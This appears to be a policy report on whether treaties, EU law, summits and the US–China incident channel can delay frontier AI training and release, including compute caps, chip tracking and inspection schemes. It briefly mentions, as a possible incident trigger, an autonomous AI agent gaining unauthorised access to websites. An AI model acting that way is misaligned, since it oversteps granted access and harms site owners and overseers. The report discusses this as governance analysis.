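# Whether international institutions can delay or constrain frontier AI development and deployment

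## The decisions, the institutions and how an effect is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train nearly all of them. Since 2023 governments have tried to deal with these models together through summits, a treaty under the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union), a reporting scheme among the G7 countries, advisory bodies at the United Nations and, in 2026, a communication line between Washington and Beijing for AI accidents. The European Union has gone further and passed a law. It is unclear how much any of this changes what the companies train and release, or when.

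Some researchers and officials think a binding agreement with inspections could hold back frontier development. Sceptics reply that powerful states sign only what suits them, so a treaty gets credit for restraint they would have shown anyway. Others put more weight on duties to report and consult than on bans, because these duties might change a developer's plans even though nobody can veto those plans. All of these claims are about decisions made mostly inside companies.

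### Who decides, and when

Company executives make the decisions about most frontier models, though officials would decide if a state programme trained one. Baker (2024) points out in *International law and advanced AI* that company control complicates diplomacy. Treaties ordinarily bind states, so a treaty rule on frontier AI binds a developer only after its government writes it into domestic law. A treaty could instead place duties directly on companies, which is less common, but states would probably still have to enforce them.

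The developer first decides how large a training run to attempt. A training run is the computation that produces a model or later improves it, and at the frontier it needs large numbers of specialised chips. Baker thinks chips are more practical for states to control than data or algorithms, because officials can count, trace and withhold them and very few firms make them. At this stage a government could refuse the chips, demand notice of the run or require a licence for it. Baker describes international versions of the last two, in which the other states in an agreement would be told of an advanced training run before it began or would have to approve it.

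European Union law already has a notice rule of roughly this kind. The AI Act, which regulates AI in the EU market, applies its strictest duties at a compute threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, explains that developers can be asked for notice this early because they allocate computing resources before training starts and so can see the threshold coming. The Commission may therefore hear of a model while it is still in training, but Article 52 sets no waiting period, so training can continue.

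Once the model works, the developer's own staff usually get it first. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release, and lists later OpenAI and Anthropic models that also went to staff early. Staff may use versions without the refusals and filters that customers get, and may let the model read the company's code or start further training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use is upstream of everything the public sees. If a company uses its best model to help build the next one, decisions about internal use also affect when the next one is released.

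Outsiders see very little of internal use, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers trying the product. California and New York require large developers to provide summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking them independently. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which suggests that it does, but it also exempts some scientific research and some testing before a model goes on the market. The rules on general-purpose models are similarly unclear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's guidelines apply duties from the start of the pre-training run, the long first phase of training. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model,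 reproduced on the same site, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

After internal use, the developer may open the model to selected users, such as business customers or outside testers, and then to everyone. Most existing government powers apply at this stage, when the developer has already had the finished model for some time. A regulator can demand tests. Baker describes a stricter regime in which a model that fails an agreed test stays off the market until its developer can show that it is safe. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the Act backs such requests with fines.

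### The institutions

In this report, an international institution is any lasting set of rules or procedures that states have agreed on, with or without an office and staff. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, uses the term about as broadly, and includes formal organisations with a founding charter, small treaty secretariats and informal clubs such as the G7.

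| Institution | Membership | Legal force | Power to stop a training run or a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China | Binding on its parties once in force; one ratification by late October 2026 | No international body can halt a model; each party chooses how to deal with companies |
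| European Union AI Act | 27 member states; covers foreign developers that sell there | Binds companies directly | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU market |
| AI summit commitments | Governments and companies that choose to sign | Voluntary | None |
| G7 Hiroshima Process and its reporting framework | Seven states and the EU; companies take part by choice | Voluntary | None |
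| United Nations advisory and expert bodies | Experts, serving all UN member states | Advice only | None |
| United States–China dialogue and incident channel | Two states | No formal agreement at its launch in September 2026 | None |

The one treaty in the table is weaker than its legal form suggests. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the treaty in September 2024 but have not ratified it. The treaty also lets parties choose how to address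 private companies. The EU declared that it will do so through the AI Act, so ratification probably adds few duties for developers selling in Europe.

Summit pledges, the G7 process and the United Nations bodies rely on advice and voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or agency can enforce. Baker described most international initiatives of 2023 and 2024 as non-binding "soft law".

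The channel between Washington and Beijing is newer and still limited. The White House announced it after a summit in September 2026, together with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That limits one use of AI but does not restrict what a company may train or release to the public.

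European Union regulations are supranational rules that bind companies directly, without each member state having to ratify them or pass its own law. The Commission has specified powers over individual models, and the EU governs a market in which large developers want to sell. No other body in the table has all three of these features, and most have none. *International AI Institutions* classifies the spread of EU rules abroad, known as the Brussels Effect, as regulation by one jurisdiction that affects others, not as the building of an international institution.

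The EU is best treated as an upper limit on what existing institutions can do by law. If EU rules cannot delay a model's release, a summit pledge is unlikely to do so by the same means, but we could infer little about summits from EU rules that succeed. A future enforced agreement between the United States and China might do more than EU law can, because it would cover the places where most frontier training happens, whereas few frontier developers train their models in Europe.

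### Five ways an institution can act

An institution can forbid a step outright. States might agree to ban training any model above some compute threshold, or to require the others' consent for it. Each state would then have to put the rule into its own law, police its own companies and convince the others that it was doing so. This takes verification, in which outsiders check that a party does what it agreed to do. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very hard, but thought a regime for smaller rivalries might be feasible. Nothing in the table forbids a frontier training run.

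An institution can also make compliance a condition of entering a market, as the EU does. A company can then meet the conditions or give up the sales. How much pressure this puts on the company depends on what the market is worth to it and on how cheaply it can sell a different version there or withdraw. Access to supplies can be used in the same way. Baker raises the possibility of denying chips to states outside an agreement, and Ho and colleagues point to the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that already keep certain chips and chip-making machines from China.

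Notification and consultation are weaker requirements. Notification is a duty to tell others of a planned step before taking it. Consultation adds a duty to hear their objections, without giving them a veto. Either can delay a developer, who has to prepare papers or wait for a meeting, and either can reveal a problem that makes the developer reconsider. A duty to give notice before training would work in these ways, but the US–China channel mostly would not, because it covers accidents that have already begun rather than plans. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for a message would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident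 must be.

A body with no authority over anyone can still influence decisions by supplying information. For example, a scientific panel might report that a certain kind of model helps people make weapons, and a regulator or company board might then act on the report. Many proposals copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments without telling them what to do. Speed is a problem for this approach. *International AI Institutions* cites the objection that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before that panel, and two decades is far longer than frontier models have existed.

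Finally, an institution can strengthen or weaken domestic opposition, meaning organised resistance to a plan within the country pursuing it. This resistance may come from legislators, employees or the public. Opponents can cite an international body's unfavourable finding or a consultation that their government skipped. Approval can have the opposite effect, called legitimation, and make a plan easier to accept. Some people, however, object to a rule because it comes from abroad. In November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A study of legal powers alone would miss an institution's influence on domestic opposition, which is also absent from the eight functions that Ho and colleagues list for international AI bodies,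 ranging from safety research to control of inputs.

### What counts as a delay

Suppose a developer announces that it will release a model on 1 March. In January, twenty states set up a consultation procedure that requires the developer to hear their objections before a release but then allows it to go ahead. The developer releases the model on 1 June, and the states claim that their procedure delayed the release by three months.

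The states may be right that the procedure caused a three-month delay, if the model was ready on 1 March and the company held it back only until the hearings ended on 1 June. But the company's own tests may have found a security flaw in January that took its engineers until 1 June to fix, in which case the procedure caused no delay. If the engineers finished on 1 May and the hearings took another month, the procedure caused a one-month delay. An outside observer could not tell these three cases apart.

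The quantity of interest is the counterfactual delay, the time between when the company took a step and when it would have taken it without the institution:

counterfactual delay = actual date − date without the institution

A postponement is the actual release date minus the announced date, and it can be larger or smaller than the counterfactual delay. Suppose the company would otherwise have released on 1 January, but learned of the coming procedure the previous autumn and announced 1 March to allow for the hearings. If it releases on 1 March, the postponement is zero and the counterfactual delay is two months. The counterfactual delay can even be negative, if an international body's approval calms critics and lets a company release earlier than it otherwise would have.

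Nobody can observe when a system would have been developed or deployed without the institution, so an investigator has to estimate that date. A developer's internal plans from before the procedure existed are probably the best evidence, but outsiders rarely get them. Comparing developers inside and outside the procedure also helps, provided that the two groups are similar. If they aren't, selection effects can lead the investigator to credit a treaty with restraint its members would have shown anyway. A company's own account is weaker evidence, because a developer may blame a regulator for a delay that had other causes, or describe a decision it made under pressure as voluntary.

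The gap between a model's release dates in two markets is an imperfect measure of regulatory delay. If a model reaches Americans in March and Europeans in June, EU rules may have caused the three-month gap, or the company may have had commercial reasons for launching at home first. If it reaches both in June, there is no gap, but the company might have held back the American release to launch everywhere at once. A delay confined to Europe matters a good deal to European customers but hardly affects the pace of frontier development, unless the lost sales are large enough to change what the company builds next.

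A developer that cancels a model may release the same abilities two months later in a successor with another name. For anyone worried about those abilities, the cancellation is then a two-month delay rather than a permanent one. It is therefore safer to track when a capability is first released than whether a particular product is. The effect of a cancellation also cannot be measured on the day it is announced, because a successor may still be coming.

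The most important practical distinction is between limits on release and limits on training. A six-month hold on public release keeps a model from outside users, including those who would misuse it. Meanwhile, the developer can still use the model in its own research, and may have more chips for the next training run because no customers are using them. The hold does not address dangers that arise inside the laboratory, and it could conceivably speed up development of the next model.

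## The view that a binding, verified agreement can hold back frontier AI

Delaying a model's release does not limit its training, so people who want to slow frontier AI development usually propose limits on training. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fifteen-article treaty that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this is far too high.

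Supporters of a treaty argue that nobody can usefully stop alone. They guess that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before somebody else did. A worldwide agreement would remove the reason to hurry if each side could see that the others had stopped. Frontier training is unusually easy to detect because the largest data centres draw as much power as a small city.

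The agreement would not have to last forever. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the aim should be to allow time for research on controlling advanced AI, and mentions 10, 30 or 50 years as possible lengths.

Other proposals share parts of this mechanism. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that sets safety standards and monitors developers, with access to advanced chips as the reward for compliance. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would have an international body certify countries. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training is in place and considers how it should end. Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI as long as it was safe, and Trager and colleagues want minimum standards rather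 than a halt. These two schemes would delay particular training runs or releases, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop the whole frontier from advancing.

### Finding the chips

An agreement on training has to start with a list of chips. Belfield thinks chips should be easier to track than nuclear equipment, because many of the steps in making an AI chip can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them.

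Under the draft treaty, governments would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to house them in a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice.

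Governments would look for undeclared clusters using sales records, electricity use, satellite images, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. The table gives their estimates of how quickly a cluster of each size could complete 10²⁴ operations, the most the treaty would allow for training a model. It also gives the date by which they hope to have registered clusters of that size.

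| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration after the treaty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each target falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The treaty text is stricter and gives governments 120 days to register everything, which looks optimistic if its drafters expect the smallest clusters to take two years.

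In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Their reason is that developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, so a group of smaller data centres could do the work of a large one.

### Limiting and inspecting the runs

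The draft treaty would not restrict training runs below 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. The treaty would ban larger runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Existing models could receive up to 10²³ operations of further training.

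This cap is low. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figure, twenty times the cap, and the EU's strictest duties begin at ten times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers cannot reliably predict that before training, so the cap limits the number of operations, which inspectors can estimate in advance.

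Inspectors would then have to check that no one was secretly using the registered chips for a banned training run. They could watch power use, install cameras or keep the chips switched off. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow connections could still serve customers but would be very bad at training.

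Scher and Thiergart describe another method, which resembles a financial audit. The operator logs what each chip has done, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a banned run. This would require great accuracy at a large site. If 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site does about 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. Less than 1% of that would be enough to break a cap of 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the work, which makes slow cables look more practical.

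A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, the treaty would therefore let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues also want both countries to run independent intelligence efforts and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures would help, but neither country would be much reassured if the other could refuse an inspection whenever it mattered.

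### How much delay a cap buys

Suppose that a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, and a developer has 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is about 40% of an H100's rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision. (The table above assumes faster, less precise arithmetic.)

training time = 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

With only 1,000 chips, the same run takes about 289 days, about 260 days longer than with 10,000. If training becomes three times as efficient over the next year, an equally capable model will take a third of the operations to train. The run will then take about 96 days on 1,000 chips and about 10 days on 10,000, so the delay from having the smaller cluster will fall to about 87 days.

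The example assumes that the chips run without interruption, that the smaller cluster has enough memory for the model, and that efficiency improves equally at both sizes. The tripling is the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. A halt might slow that rate, since researchers test many ideas on large clusters, but nobody knows by how much.

A cap on operations weakens in the same way. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train this model in the first year. If efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model needs 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, and it fits under the cap about a month later. If the developer would otherwise have trained the model at once, the cap has delayed it by a little over two years. Adopting the same cap a year later delays that model by only about one year.

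After that, the cap would still slow frontier progress because developers could no longer combine better methods with more chips, but it would not stop it. Finke likewise says that even a limit below what developers commonly use will not pause progress, because data and algorithms keep improving.

To hold capabilities constant at this rate, members would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to about 5 in the first year and fewer than 2 in the second. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the United States or China wanted the restraint to weaken, it could refuse to approve lower limits.

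### Certifying regulators instead of capping training

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's regulator applied agreed minimum standards, and certify the countries whose regulators did. They would leave the companies to domestic regulators and avoid international limits on individual training runs. They model the proposal on the international bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

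A cap makes a training run of 10²⁵ operations illegal however careful the developer is, whereas certification lets the run go ahead if the national regulator is satisfied. The delay under certification therefore depends on the standard. A standard that no current model could meet would amount to a ban, but a developer that passes in three weeks may lose only those three weeks, or no time if it does the paperwork while waiting for chips.

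Under certification, regulators could also set conditions for release and deal with a dangerous small model that a compute cap would miss. Unlike a cap, certification would not automatically weaken as training became more efficient. But outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a regulator is doing its job, and a government with a leading AI company has a reason to be lenient. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government that found the standards inconvenient might move its most advanced work into a military programme.

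Belfield's agency falls somewhere in between. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, but would begin by checking published documents and only later try inspections. Belfield expects its members to be the United States and its allies, without China. The agency could help with safety standards among its members, but it would not by itself restrain China, one of the two countries where most frontier training happens.

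### Penalties for outsiders and terms for leaving

Some governments would stay out and hope to profit from the restraint of others. All these proposals use trade restrictions to discourage this. Scher and colleagues would have members refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders. If that failed, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Belfield would allow exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met his agency's standards. He thinks the threat would last because chips go out of date too quickly for a stockpile to keep anyone at the frontier for long.

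Trager and colleagues also propose a ban on imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. A country might have to enforce this ban to keep its own certificate, so making exceptions would put its trade at risk. It is unclear how customs officers would apply the ban, since they can't tell from a machine part whether an AI model helped to design it.

Restricting chip sales would hurt countries that buy all their chips much more than countries that make some, and Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Their treaty would also allow sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never signed. They make the threat explicit because they think this will make it a better deterrent. It might deter a small state, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing the other's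 data centres over a training run.

International inspectors do not have such powers. Wasil points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but that the UN Security Council, where Russia backed Syria, imposed nothing stricter. Violations proved by an AI inspectorate could likewise go unpunished.

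An agreement also needs a way to end. Scher and colleagues set no date, but suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent several years building a record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A member could leave earlier on 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government leaving to resume training would have a strong reason to refuse.

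Finke assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Such an agreement has to be easier to leave, because a member that feels trapped can break it. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a case where an outsider has just acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to stay ahead. A member that left with 10,000 chips could then finish the run in the example above within another month.

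Finke also compares possible conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and developers can spend the final months preparing to rush ahead. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but governments may disagree about how much progress is enough. As a compromise, Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation drafts the conditions. If members cannot agree on them by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.

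So deadlock would eventually end Finke's cap, whereas the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would stay in place but become less effective as algorithms improved. In both cases, one determined great power could weaken the agreement without openly violating it.

### Inspections can reveal secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections thorough enough to show that a state is keeping its promises may also reveal things its rival can exploit. If no inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two states may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

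AI developers have many commercial secrets to protect. The draft treaty would give international staff supervised access to the code and data for licensed runs, and copies of the models on request. Its technical body would also pass the information it received, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, so an American company could reasonably fear that its methods would reach Chinese competitors. Fear of losing commercial secrets has blocked inspections before. Belfield recalls that it led American drug companies to lobby in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty.

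Trager and colleagues propose reducing this danger by keeping foreign inspectors out of companies. But a government that distrusts its rival may not trust the rival's regulator either.

Scher and Thiergart look for checks that reveal less. Inspectors can count chips and slow the connections between them without seeing any code. A sealed processor attached to each chip might eventually confirm that the chip was doing only permitted work, without disclosing anything else. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips, but they also said the vast majority of the methods in their survey needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features built into the chips and still expected these to take two to five years.

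Secrets seem easier to protect under a ban than under a licence. Inspectors mostly need to know where the chips are and how they are connected to confirm that nobody is doing a large training run, but they have to know what the developer is training and how before they can approve one. The secrecy objection is therefore strongest against the treaty's licences for medium-sized runs. Negotiators could ban those runs too, but they would give up more useful AI.

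### Hidden sites and non-members

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. If just 1,000 of these escaped registration, their owner could reach the treaty's cap in 12 days. Even good inspectors might easily miss a site that small.

An owner who reaches the cap still doesn't have a frontier model. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 chips would need more than three years to do 10²⁶ operations, and the owner would have to keep technicians, suppliers and electricity use secret throughout. A low cap gives inspectors that time to detect the work, and I think it is the best answer to the problem of small hidden sites. But the time needed depends on training efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year for two years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about four months.

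Countries outside the agreement could build frontier AI openly. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join, which is plausible because chip-making is concentrated in a few countries. The argument is much weaker if the United States or China stays out, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. By Finke's figures, Chinese models trail American ones by around seven months, so the United States could not hold back for long while China continued.

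### Progress that needs little computing power

All these schemes rely on frontier AI needing many chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. Steady improvement would give members some warning, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would shorten the 289-day run in the example to about 40 days.

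Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training. Governments would prohibit or monitor work on more efficient training of general AI, on training across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. Researchers could not publish or teach the prohibited work. Inspectors would interview people who used to work in the field, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and think that only some hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

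Restricting research would probably slow the large, well-funded teams that produce most advances, because they need salaries, colleagues and chips. It would do less to slow a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if an approach that needed far less computing power succeeded. They also dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because a cap on computing power would otherwise become ineffective within a few years.

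An existing model could also undermine a cap on training if it could do AI research well, because its owner could use it to find better algorithms on chips meant only for running finished models. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using existing models for, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Negotiators would need to check whether that was still true before relying on the cap.

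## The view that institutions follow power, and what studies of treaties show

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would need the United States and China to accept limits on their own developers. Sceptics doubt that either country would accept such limits unless it had to give up very little. Much of this doubt comes from realism, a school of thought in international relations that explains what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them.

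### From anarchy to weak institutions

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state has some ability to attack others. No state can be sure what another intends, and intentions can change. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

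None of these assumptions implies conflict by itself. Mearsheimer argues that together they give states reason to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek more power than their rivals. A state considering an agreement will therefore care about relative gains, meaning whether its rival would gain more than it does. It will also worry about cheating, especially in military matters, where new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly. He concludes that powerful states create institutions that preserve or increase their own power, and that the rules have little influence of their own. His example is NATO. He thinks the balance between the two superpowers kept Europe stable during the Cold War, and that the alliance was mostly an American tool for managing that balance.

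Mearsheimer was writing about war and peace. His argument applies to AI only if governments see frontier models as a source of national power. If governments see the models mainly as products, trade is a better comparison, and both Mearsheimer and the scholars he criticises expect cooperation to be easier in trade than in security.

Suppose that governments see AI as a source of power, that American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers, and that both countries accept a cap that stops the leaders where they are. Chinese developers would reach the cap seven months later, ending the American lead. Both countries might be safer, but only the United States would have given up an advantage. A realist would expect the United States to refuse, or to ask for a lower cap on Chinese developers, which China would refuse.

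Realism allows for some agreements between rivals. Mearsheimer accepts that they can make deals that roughly match the distribution of power and settle fears of cheating, and he counts the superpowers' arms control agreements among these. This makes the theory harder to test, because almost any treaty between two great powers can look afterwards like a reflection of their power.

Two replies appeared in the same journal. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, asked why governments would invest in institutions if institutions did not matter. Mearsheimer's explanation was that American policymakers find realism distasteful and deceive themselves. Keohane and Martin found this hard to reconcile with the large role that realist ideas play in policy discussions. Ruggie (1995) pointed out that American officials after 1945 had institutional as well as strategic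 aims in their dealings with the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists of the time opposed them.

These replies suggest that power alone does not determine which institutions states build. But a government can build an institution for its own reasons and still ignore it when the stakes are high. Neither reply settles whether rules can stop a great power from doing something it badly wants to do, which is what we need to know for frontier AI.

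### Why good compliance can mean very little

States keep most of the treaties they join, and some scholars concluded from this that penalties hardly matter and that consultation and technical help are enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that compliance is high but dispute that conclusion. They compare states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it picks easy pieces. States also pick their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

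In their view, the important measure is depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Counterfactual delay is the same comparison, measured in time. If no developer plans a training run above 10²⁶ operations next year and states agree on a cap of 10²⁷, every state will comply, but the cap will delay nothing.

Deeper limits are harder to sustain because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The invented numbers below illustrate this for two states that agree to limit training. Each state's gain is zero if there is no agreement.

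| Limit on training | Yearly gain to each state if both comply | Gain to a state in a year when it alone cheats | Extra gain from cheating | Years without the agreement that cancel the extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Deep | 6 | 36 | 30 | 5 |

The last column is the extra gain divided by the yearly gain. Cheating is unprofitable only if the other state threatens to suspend the agreement for longer than this many years. A one-year suspension almost deters cheating on the shallow limit but is far too short for the deep one.

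Downs and colleagues work through a similar example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A threat to end cooperation for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs. Even a threat to end it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because losses in the distant future count for little at the 5% interest rate they assume.

The same discounting would apply to an AI agreement. At their discount factor of 0.95, losing the agreement forever costs a cheater as much as losing 19 undiscounted years of its benefits:

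0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19

If cheating were worth more than that, the threat of ending the agreement would not deter it. This could happen if the first state to build a much stronger AI could then ignore any penalty. Inspectors would have to catch the training run before it finished. The inspection plans in the treaty proposals aim to do this, which would address the problem better than harsher penalties.

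Several famous treaties look shallow on this test. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also note that most cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. This last example is weaker, since companies may have cut emissions early in anticipation of the treaty.

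The great powers' Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much deeper, and its members broke it often. It limited warships converted to aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew of or suspected.

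Penalties seem to have worked better against oil pollution. Until 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and ships discharged several times the legal amount. A new convention then required separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all ships complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. This case resembles AI regulation more than most arms control does, because the rule covered equipment that inspectors could see and the penalty applied to companies.

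Some deep treaties have lacked strong penalties. The 1991 START treaty cut the superpowers' nuclear warheads by about 40%, and the earlier INF treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. Downs and colleagues respond that the political system that would have built more weapons was disappearing, so these treaties may have been shallower than they look. This is plausible for START but less convincing for the INF treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it dissolved. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all penalties and dispute procedures combined. Governments that came to fear AI more might therefore accept deep limits without strong penalties, though the treaty would then be only part of the reason for their restraint.

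### The sceptical case about AI

Anton Leicht's essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which seems to date from 2025, applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks no major AI power has much reason to want a treaty that the others could accept. The United States has most of the frontier developers and controls much of the chip supply, so it could change how companies develop AI through its own laws and needs little from other countries. A Chinese plan would fail without American support, because Washington would be suspicious of anyone who joined it. Smaller powers have little leverage and know less about AI than the two governments they would be trying to restrain.

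Verification adds to the difficulty. Leicht accepts that researchers have made it more technically feasible, but argues that both great powers increasingly guard their best models as strategic assets and would not trust the inspectors.

He also thinks that governments disagree too much about how important AI is. His evidence is how other governments reacted to an American plan to sort countries into three tiers with different access to advanced chips. If they had understood the stakes, he argues, India would have fought its place in the second tier, and the European Union would have protested strongly against the plan for splitting its members between tiers. Their mild reaction suggested to him that their diplomats were not paying attention.

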